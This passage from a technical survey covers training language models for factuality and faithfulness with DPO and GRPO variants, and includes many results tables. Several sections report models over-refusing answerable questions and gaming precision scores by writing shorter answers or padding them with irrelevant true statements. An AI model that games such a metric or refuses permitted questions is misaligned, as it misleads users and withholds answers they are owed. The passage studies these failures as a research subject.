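| SENTINEL plus a context term with masked images | 13.5 | 8.6 |

mDPO hardly changed the answers to direct questions, so comparing images with random crops doesn't seem to teach a model to check for particular objects. Choosing the masked objects carefully also made a difference. Training on images with randomly chosen objects masked gave 37.2% in descriptions, about twice the rate of HII-DPO.

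The last row uses the mDPO context term, with the original photograph as *c* and the masked one as *c'*. This model had by far the lowest rates, but its descriptions became shorter and more cautious, and its accuracy on ScienceQA, a general test, fell from 69.2% with SENTINEL alone to 67.9%. *HII-DPO* attributes this to statements that remain true of the altered image. For example, if the response is "It opened in 1987 and has a café" and only the year is missing from the altered page, the loss also makes the true statement about the café less likely when the model is given that page.

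### The same question with and without the evidence

Most tests of faithfulness use different questions for contexts that contain the answer and contexts that don't, so a model could do well on both by recognising the type of question. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark, PFaithBench, by pairing each question with both kinds of context. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. In the sufficient passage, compulsory education began "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient version leaves out those words. The model is instructed to answer only from the passage, or to write "I don't know" if it can't.

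Over-answering is the share of insufficient contexts for which the model answers anyway. Over-abstention is the share of sufficient contexts for which it declines. Decision accuracy is the share of question pairs for which the model answers with the sufficient context and declines with the insufficient one. Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be correct. A model that always answers or always declines has a decision accuracy of zero, and one that declines at random can't average more than 25%.

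The table gives averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions, in percent:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
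| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |

Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 models tested, the newest of which date from April 2026. Reasoning before answering doubled over-answering in Qwen3.6 27B but nearly halved it in Qwen3.5 9B, which had the highest strict accuracy of all.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the over-answering to memory, though memory can be hard to separate from inference. In one example, an altered passage says the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and Llama 3.3 70B answers Catalan. When that sentence is removed, the model answers Spanish. But the passage still says she was born in Havana, and the model reasoned from that.

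Their training experiments show how a model can learn to decline without checking the evidence. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's answers to the same input and compares each with the group's average. With an insufficient context, declining earned +1 and answering −1. With a sufficient one, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong one 0, and declining −1. The figures below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B:

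| Training data | Multi-step, over-answering | Multi-step, over-abstention | Single-step, over-answering | Single-step, over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient contexts for multi-step questions, insufficient for single-step | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient contexts for single-step questions, insufficient for multi-step | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
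| Both contexts for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

In the two mismatched datasets, the type of question predicted whether declining would be rewarded, just as the cautious opening predicted the label in the museum pairs. The model learned to recognise the type of question. When every question came with both contexts, its strict accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-step questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-step ones. It also rose from 19.1% to 42.4% on altered documents from ConFiQA, which wasn't in the training data.

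The proportion of sufficient to insufficient contexts in the training data also matters, and an even mix worked best overall. Two Llama models trained only on sufficient contexts answered nearly every question whose context lacked the answer. All three models tested had a strict accuracy of zero when trained only on insufficient contexts.

### Teaching a model to decline

The same design works for DPO, with two pairs per question. With the full page, "It opened in 1987." is preferred to "The document does not say". With the year deleted, the preference is reversed. Suppose training changes the odds of answering against declining by the same factor for both pages, which gives a margin of *m* on the first pair and −*m* on the second. The average loss is

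$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at *m* = 0, where it equals ln 2, the loss before training. A change that ignores the page therefore can't lower the loss. If 90% of the pairs favoured declining, a general shift towards declining could reduce the loss to 0.325. Balanced pairs need no change to the DPO loss, so the original derivation still applies.

Trust-Align comes close to this design. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built 19,000 DPO pairs from questions combined with different sets of relevant and irrelevant documents. If the documents lack the answer, the preferred response is an apology for not finding it, and the dispreferred one is an attempt to answer. If they contain the answer, the preferred response gives it with citations. The dispreferred responses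 come from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and include unnecessary refusals. Of the faulty responses they collected, 13,067 were answers where the model should have declined, and 8,786 were refusals where it should have answered. If the final pairs kept this ratio, a general shift towards refusing could lower their loss only from 0.693 to 0.674.

The models learned to decline questions only when the training data included the pairs with unanswerable questions. Without these pairs, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B answered every question in the ASQA test set, although the documents supported an answer to only 64%. Adding the pairs reduced the share answered to 65% and 56%, and raised the average of the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for answering and declining from 39 to about 66 for both models. A model that answered 65% of the questions at random would score about 50, so the trained models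 do respond to the documents, but not reliably.

They also decline too often. The table gives percentages for LLaMA-3-8B after Trust-Align:

| Test set | Questions that are answerable | Questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64 | 56 | at least 12 |
| QAMPARI | 30 | 22 | at least 24 |
| ELI5 | 21 | 16 | at least 25 |
| ExpertQA | 31 | 16 | at least 48 |

The last column assumes that the model never answered an unanswerable question, so the true figures are higher. The answerable share for ExpertQA is inferred from the scores of models that answered every question. ExpertQA is also the only one of the four sets that supplied no training questions, which suggests that over-refusal gets worse on unfamiliar material. LLaMA-3.2-3B answered only 7% of ExpertQA's questions, so it declined at least three quarters of the answerable ones. Some of these refusals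 may be defensible, because a question counts as answerable if the documents support even one claim in the reference answer.

Still, the alternatives were more extreme. When Song and colleagues gave the untrained LLaMA-3-8B two worked examples instead, it answered fewer than 4% of the questions in every set. When trained with FRONT, an earlier method for citations, the model answered at least 99%.

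DPO itself may contribute little to the decision to decline. On the combined F1 score for answering and declining, Trust-Align beat SFT alone in 17 of 27 comparisons, often by less than a point. For LLaMA-3-8B, SFT was slightly better on all three test sets. DPO had a clearer advantage in citation quality, winning 25 of 27 comparisons. Declining seems to depend more on having both answerable and unanswerable questions in the training data than on the training method.

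## How does DPO reduce false claims in long answers?

When two answers differ only in a year, comparing them shows which word was wrong, but longer answers seldom differ in just one place. Suppose the visitor asks for a short history of the museum without supplying the guidebook page, and the model writes two answers of ten claims each. Eight claims are true in the preferred answer and five in the dispreferred one. DPO pushes up the whole preferred answer, including its two false claims, and pushes down the whole dispreferred answer, including its five true ones. DPO therefore pushes seven of the twenty claims in the wrong direction. This is the credit problem, which arises because the label applies to a whole answer rather than to each claim.

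Over many such pairs, DPO still favours true claims. For every five downward pushes, true claims get eight upward pushes and false claims get two. The net push is three in the right direction for each kind, or six in total. Without the seven misdirected pushes (five down on true claims and two up on false ones), the total would be thirteen.

This count assumes that every claim gets an equal push, which is only roughly true. If both answers make a claim in the same words, the two pushes mostly cancel, and any push on a token is weak when the model already gives it a probability near 1. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that equal coefficients in the loss don't give tokens equal influence. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the reward of each token in one pair of answers after DPO. The rewards were nearly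 uniform, but they were lower for a few wrong tokens, including an incorrect number. DPO can apparently locate some errors from whole-answer labels, but one example isn't enough to show how often it does.

### Ranking answers by their true claims

To rank long answers by factuality, developers need a way to score them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by chatbots into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of an answer *y* is

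$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the questions it doesn't decline. ChatGPT's biographies, with about 35 facts each, scored 58%. Even single sentences often mixed true and false, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, but an automatic version estimated a model's score to within two points, which made it practical to rank thousands of answers.

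The score ignores what an answer leaves out. An answer that makes a single claim, which is true, gets 100%, while an answer with eight true claims out of ten gets 80%. DPO can therefore raise the score by making answers much shorter, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) accepts a pair only if its two answers differ in length by no more than about 10%.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used such scores to make DPO pairs without human labels. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, then scored every answer. They paired each answer with every other answer to the same prompt and used the higher-scoring one as the preferred response. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

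The two scores tested were FActScore and a score that needs no reference text because it relies on the model's own confidence. For the second score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer. This measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether the claim is right. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim still scores 0.95. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how many of the model's other answers make the same claim. Neither the confidence score nor this count can detect an error that the model makes every time.

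The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, as average numbers of claims per answer:

| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat, for comparison | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

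With FActScore pairs, the model made fewer false claims and more true ones, despite the credit problem. Confidence pairs reduced false claims in biographies almost as well, but the model also made slightly fewer true ones.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to measure the results, so the model could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. They therefore had people check answers from Llama-1-7B, which confirmed that most of the gain was real. In the human checks, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. FActScore showed a similar improvement for the biographies but a larger one for the medical answers, from 53% to 81%.

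### Factuality as one goal among several

Tian and colleagues trained only for factuality, but a general assistant also has to write stories, where counting true claims makes little sense. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, combined factuality with instruction following. Their model, Llama-2-70B, first separates instructions that need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

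In FLAME, the model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 instructions and rates how well they follow the instruction, which yields ordinary preference pairs. For factual instructions, a separate checker also picks out the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims. These form a second pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. DPO trains on both kinds of pair. FLAME also changes the SFT step, so that the model trains on its own answers to factual instructions and on human answers to the rest.

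The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and compare each model with the one trained by ordinary SFT and DPO:

| Training of Llama-2-70B | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 27.1 |
| SFT, DPO on instruction pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| SFT, DPO on factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 | 40.8 |
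| SFT, DPO on both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 | 51.7 |
| Changed SFT only | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 29.1 |
| Changed SFT, DPO on both (FLAME) | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Training on ordinary instruction pairs added about eight false claims to each biography, because the model learned to write longer answers. FLAME's FActScore was 5.6 points higher than that model's, and it did no worse on general instructions. The changed SFT step accounts for three or four of those points, depending on which change is added first, and the factuality pairs account for the rest. But FLAME scored lower than the model with only the changed SFT step, and lower than the pretrained model prompted with five examples, which reached 53.1%. On biographies, the factuality pairs therefore offset part of the drop in factuality caused by general preference training.

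In a smaller experiment with Llama-2-7B, DPO made the model less accurate even though the preferred responses were more accurate than the dispreferred ones. Lin and colleagues let the model search for information before writing some biographies, which raised their FActScore from 39% to 55%. They used these as preferred responses and the model's unaided biographies as dispreferred ones. After DPO, the model's FActScore when writing without search fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both responses were unaided and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, DPO raised the score from 37.9% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on facts a model doesn't know encourages it to make facts up.

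### Leaving out the misleading sentences

Even with better ranking, the preferred answer usually still contains errors, so the credit problem remains. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes which sentences count in the loss. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and a checker called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form the pair.

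The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its sentences. Write *r̂*(*s*) for the part that belongs to sentence *s*, which is beta times the log-ratio of its probability, given the preceding text, under the policy and the reference model. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{s \in T_w} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in F_l} \hat r(s)\right)$$

where *T*<sub>w</sub> contains the sentences of the preferred answer that the checker labels correct, and *F*<sub>l</sub> contains the sentences of the dispreferred answer that it labels false. If each claim in the museum example has its own sentence, Mask-DPO pushes eight true claims up and five false ones down, and it ignores the seven that DPO would push the wrong way. The masked sum is no longer the log-ratio of a whole answer, so the derivation of DPO from RLHF doesn't cover this loss.

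Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions from ANAH, a set of factual questions on many topics. They tested it on 177 ANAH questions about new topics and on biographies, which weren't in the training data. All figures are percentages except the claims per biography:

| Training | ANAH, correct sentences | ANAH, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
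|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Method of Tian and colleagues | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.4 | 23.4 | – | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs achieved about two thirds of the improvement on ANAH, by either measure, and the mask added the remaining third. DPO-Positive, which is designed to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling, scored 67.1% on the first measure, slightly below plain DPO. Likelihood displacement was therefore probably not the main obstacle here.

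The biography results are harder to attribute to the mask. Mask-DPO beat the method of Tian and colleagues by only 1.4 points, and the two methods used different checkers to choose their preference pairs. The Mask-DPO model made half as many false claims but also 28% fewer true ones, even though the mask is supposed to protect true claims.

### How much depends on the checker

Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 both to choose the training pairs and to produce the scores in the first column of the table, and its developers had trained it on data from the same domain. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the results. When measured by FActScore, the mask added 2.1 points on ANAH instead of 9.1.

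The gap may arise partly because ANAH-v2 counts sentences without any facts as correct. Mask-DPO rewards such sentences in a preferred answer, and each one raises the share of correct sentences without telling the reader anything. For example, the trained model's sample answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, ends with a sentence saying it hopes the explanation helps, which adds nothing to the answer's FActScore.

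Mask-DPO can tolerate some random errors by the checker. If the checker mislabelled one claim in ten in the museum example, Mask-DPO would on average push 11.7 claims the right way and 0.7 the wrong way. If it labelled claims by tossing a coin, 35% of the pushes would be wrong, the same share as under DPO, provided that the two answers were still ranked correctly. Consistent errors are worse, because a checker that always accepted the incorrect date 1985 would train the model to give that date.

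Sentences are also too coarse a unit when one contains both true and false claims, as two fifths of ChatGPT's sentences did in the study by Min and colleagues. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better but had no checker that could provide them. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) raises the separate objection that masked sentences remain in the text the model reads during training. If the preferred answer opens with a false sentence, the model still learns to write the later sentences as a continuation of it.

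Gu and colleagues also repeated the experiment, giving the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the dispreferred ones. After training, 39.4% of its sentences on ANAH were correct, a smaller share than before. Its answers had grown from about five sentences to nearly thirteen. It had apparently learned to write as if it had a document, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found.

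### Correcting the labels and adding a margin

A preference label can also favour the less accurate answer outright, like the hypothetical annotator who preferred the confident sentence about Sydney to "Canberra". The method that Chaduvula and colleagues propose, F-DPO, corrects such pairs. It appeared in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a label *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer has a 1 and the other a 0, F-DPO swaps them. The loss on each pair is then

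$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

where *m* is the usual DPO margin, *h*<sub>w</sub> and *h*<sub>l</sub> are the labels of the preferred and dispreferred answers after any swap, and λ is a setting, 100 in the main experiments. If both answers have the same label, this is the ordinary DPO loss. If only the preferred answer is factual, the model needs a margin larger by βλ to reach the same loss.

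The weight of a training step on such a pair is βσ(βλ − *m*). With β at 0.1 and λ at 100, the added margin makes this weight start at almost 0.1, twice the weight under DPO. It falls to 0.05, where DPO starts, only after the log-odds of the two answers have shifted by 100 nats. The same formula explains why λ matters little once it is large. The starting weight is already 0.088 when λ is 20, and Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results for all values from 50 to 100. But the decline in weight also limits how hard training keeps pushing the two answers apart, so delaying it could make likelihood displacement worse.

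They trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers to held-out prompts for factuality from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored below 5:

| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO with swapped labels | Margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
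| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | – | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | – | 30.0 |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO beat it on all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than before training.

These scores don't measure false claims alone. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that agreed to help break an agency's encryption, and 9 to F-DPO's refusal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, few answers scored below 5 before training, and F-DPO changed that share by at most two percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest gain in the table, the share on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. TruthfulQA, a test with fixed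 answers, gives better evidence that F-DPO improves factuality. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct option 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after standard DPO.

### Relabelling or margin?

Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two parts of F-DPO separately on five models. The average rate was 20.0% with DPO, 16.3% with label swapping alone, 13.1% with the margin alone and 7.9% with both. The margin accounts for 57% to 69% of the improvement, depending on which part is added first, and label swapping accounts for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, however, label swapping alone did slightly better than the full method.

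The effects of the swap and the margin overlap, though. Without the swap, a mislabelled pair has *h*<sub>l</sub> − *h*<sub>w</sub> = −1, so the formula adds to the margin instead of subtracting from it. With beta at 0.1 and λ at 100, the pair's starting weight is about 1/11,000 of what it would be under DPO. If the training code follows the formula, the "margin only" version nearly ignores mislabelled pairs. Some of the margin's apparent gain in the experiment may therefore come from learning less from these pairs.

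F-DPO does not solve the credit problem. Its labelling prompt marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual error, unsupported claim or vague statement. In the museum example, both answers contain false claims, so both get a 1. F-DPO therefore adds no margin and does not swap the answers, even if an annotator preferred the one with only five true claims. Of the 45,000 training pairs, 10,000 have hallucinations in both answers. Removing these pairs made three of the five models worse and two better.

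### From world knowledge to a supplied document

These methods all aim at factuality, but ranking answers by checked claims also works for faithfulness. FActScore tests whether a chosen source supports each claim, so a developer only has to replace Wikipedia with the supplied document and include that document in the model's input. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to summaries of hospital stays. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight summaries from each set of patient records, and a separate checker compared their claims with the records. The two summaries in a pair could differ in length by at most six claims, so that neither was preferred merely for saying less.

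Standard DPO on only 1,513 such pairs reduced the share of claims that contradict the records from 11.6% to 6.4%, as judged by GPT-4o, which hadn't helped to choose the pairs. Supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. In 100 blind comparisons, two researchers in medical text generation found the trained model more faithful in 56 and the untrained one in 18. On records from 1,000 other patients, however, the share of contradicting claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. DPO with randomly chosen pairs hardly helped even on the first set of patients, so the gain came from the choice of pairs.

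The checker used to build these pairs was poor at judging single claims. When it was most confident that a claim contradicted the records, it was right only 29% of the time. Its errors partly average out over a whole summary, which may be why the ranking still worked. If Mask-DPO relied on such a checker, most of the claims it trained the model to make less likely would not contradict the records.

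A model's confidence is the wrong test for faithfulness to a document, because the model may be sure of a date that the document contradicts. The warning from Lin and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues against preferred answers written with a document doesn't apply if the document stays in the input, because the model can find the facts it needs there. REFO, a method that prefers answers written with the document, made models follow documents more often.

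The Mask-DPO loss can be used for faithfulness without changes, given a checker that compares each sentence with the supplied document. OPA-DPO already does something similar for images by giving sentences different weights. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this finer marking is needed. When Qwen3-8B answered financial questions with supplied evidence, on average only 2.8% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, but 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination. The BALTO method, which uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, penalizes only the wrong tokens, such as the "11.4%" in a false statement about revenue, and rewards the supported claims by the same total amount.

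Some faithfulness pairs avoid much of the credit problem without a mask. In *TrueBrief*, the preferred summary is meant to be free of errors. When both summaries contain the same true sentence, DPO pushes its probability up in the preferred summary and down in the rejected one, and the two effects largely cancel.

F-DPO's relabelling also applies to general preference data in which annotators chose the more fluent answer over the one the document supports. It would not change pairs like "1987 over 1985", which are built with the correct answer as the preferred one. In a dataset of such pairs, the added margin would be the same for every pair, so it would only strengthen and prolong the push toward the preferred answer over the rejected one.

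## What does better faithfulness cost, and does online reinforcement learning avoid it?

A model can raise its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, without giving a better answer. Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so the model can say less. It can also replace risky details with vaguer ones, such as giving the century instead of the year, or pad the answer with safe statements. If a short history of a museum makes ten claims and eight are true, adding ten obvious truths about museums in general raises precision from 80% to 90%, although both false claims remain.

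*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025 and revised in July 2026, reports a case of such padding. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in training gave a detailed and precise answer that was mostly irrelevant to the question. It said that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### How training data can teach brevity

Removing a false claim makes an answer shorter, so the more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one. If that holds across a dataset, DPO can lower its loss by making the model stop sooner. This is the same kind of shortcut as the cautious opening in the museum pairs, and it is why the researchers accepted only pairs of nearly equal length.

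They had no such rule for the earlier SFT stage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Picking the most precise of ten answers favours short ones even when length has no effect on accuracy. If each claim has a 60% chance of being right, an answer with three claims is entirely right about one time in five, and an answer with 20 claims almost never is. Picking the least precise answer favours short ones for the same reason, so the bias should matter less for a preference pair, which uses both the most and the least precise answers.

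### GRPO and the comparison with DPO

Online reinforcement learning has the model write new answers throughout training. The usual method is now Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. For each question, the current model writes a group of *N* answers, a scoring system gives each a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

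$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, usually with a KL penalty as in RLHF. Suppose four answers to the museum question are 1987, 1985, 1985 and 1991, and only 1987 gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25.

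A DPO pair of 1987 and 1985 doesn't include the answer 1991, so policy B, which mostly gives other years, can have a low DPO loss. GRPO scores the model's own samples, so a model that drifted towards other years would lose reward for them. GRPO still has the credit problem, because it applies the advantage to every token of an answer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) objects that this is too coarse when only a small part of the answer is hallucinated.

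The researchers started the DPO and GRPO runs from the same SFT model. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 further questions and scored them with VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. For each question, they kept the pair with the largest difference in precision, if it was more than ten points and the two answers were nearly the same length. This gave 3,700 pairs. The GRPO run used the same questions, with four new answers to each.

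These are averages over six benchmarks of questions that need long factual answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer, so a win rate of 50% means no change in helpfulness:

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

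DPO and online reinforcement learning had about the same precision, with DPO slightly ahead on three of the six benchmarks. They differed in helpfulness. Missing information alone can't explain DPO's low win rate, because its answers contained more supported claims than the original model's. On FACTORY, a set of especially hard questions, supported claims more than doubled, from 7.8 to 16.4, but the win rate was only 30.1%. The extra claims probably didn't help answer the questions.

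A win rate from a judge model is an imperfect measure of helpfulness. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat the related Qwen2.5-32B in 68% of comparisons on these benchmarks, although its precision was 13 points lower. GPT-4o, the judge, evidently picks some answers with more false claims, so a model that stops inventing details may lose a few comparisons in which its answer was more helpful. This bias can't explain the gap in win rate between DPO and GRPO, however, because their precision was almost the same.

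### The algorithm or the reward?

The two runs had different targets. The researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision alone. The full GRPO reward was

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer beats the original model's}]$$

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. In the main run λ was 0 and μ was 0.1, so beating the original model's answer was worth as much as ten points of precision. The win rate measures almost the same thing with a different judge. GRPO therefore trained for the measure on which it came out ahead, and DPO did not.

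The researchers also ran GRPO with other rewards:

| GRPO reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (main run) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

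Removing the relevance term lowers GRPO's win rate from 54.4% to 43.5%, which erases about two thirds of its lead over DPO. With precision and detail as the reward, GRPO produced the most precise answers of all, but its win rate was below DPO's because it added general statements that were true but less relevant. So online training doesn't prevent less relevant answers if the reward doesn't measure relevance.

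GRPO trained for precision alone still beat DPO by 5.7 points in win rate, and also scored higher on precision and supported claims. The algorithm itself may explain some of this lead, but even here the targets differ slightly. The GRPO reward discourages very short answers because it divides by *T* + 1, so a single true claim earns only 0.5, while ten claims with eight supported earn 0.73. The DPO pairs apparently had no such correction, and their answers seem to come from the original model, prompted with two examples, rather than from the SFT model that DPO then trained.

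The missing experiment is DPO on pairs chosen with the relevance term included. If that term raised DPO's win rate by as much as it raised GRPO's, DPO's would reach about 49%, close to the original model. In a fair test, the SFT model would write the answers, and both methods would use the same questions, reward and number of scored answers. A third run, with DPO on answers that the current model writes during training, would separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss. FLAME used a mixture of instruction pairs and factuality pairs, which is a reason to expect DPO can pursue both goals, though it didn't include a GRPO run.

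### The same score for both methods

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, came closer to a matched comparison by using VeriScore precision for both methods. For DPO, they sampled eight answers per question and took the two furthest apart in precision, again with lengths within 10%. For GRPO, VeriScore precision was the whole reward. They also tested a stricter reward of their own, which is 1 if retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. The results for Qwen3-8B are in percent, with AlpacaEval as the measure of general helpfulness:

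| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO, VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

When both methods targeted the same score, GRPO removed far more false claims than DPO but also reduced helpfulness far more. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by contrast, DPO was the method that lost helpfulness. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO was only slightly less helpful than DPO, scoring 38.4 on AlpacaEval against DPO's 39.6, while 46.9% of its claims were false, against 58.7% for DPO.

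One run per method can't show which has the better trade-off, because GRPO may have moved further from the starting model. A better test would vary beta for DPO and the KL penalty for GRPO, then compare false claims at equal helpfulness, much as Rafailov and colleagues compared rewards at equal KL divergence in their film-review experiment. The table does show that the reward is important, since changing it while keeping GRPO recovered nearly all the lost helpfulness.

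The all-or-nothing reward works partly because padding an answer can't increase it. Adding ten harmless true statements to the museum history raises its precision from 80% to 90%, but the answer still contains two errors, so its reward is still zero. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore precision wrote more superficial descriptions, as expected if general truths receive partial credit.

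The reward does encourage brevity. If each claim is right 95% of the time, an answer with one claim earns the reward 95% of the time, and an answer with ten earns it only 60% of the time. The KL penalty has to counteract this. In one experiment, a coefficient of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. Training mostly removed wrong claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

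For faithfulness to a document, the all-or-nothing reward would need a stricter check that the document supports each claim. If the model adds that the museum occupies a former railway depot and the document doesn't mention one, the answer would still earn its reward under the existing check because nothing in the document contradicts the claim.

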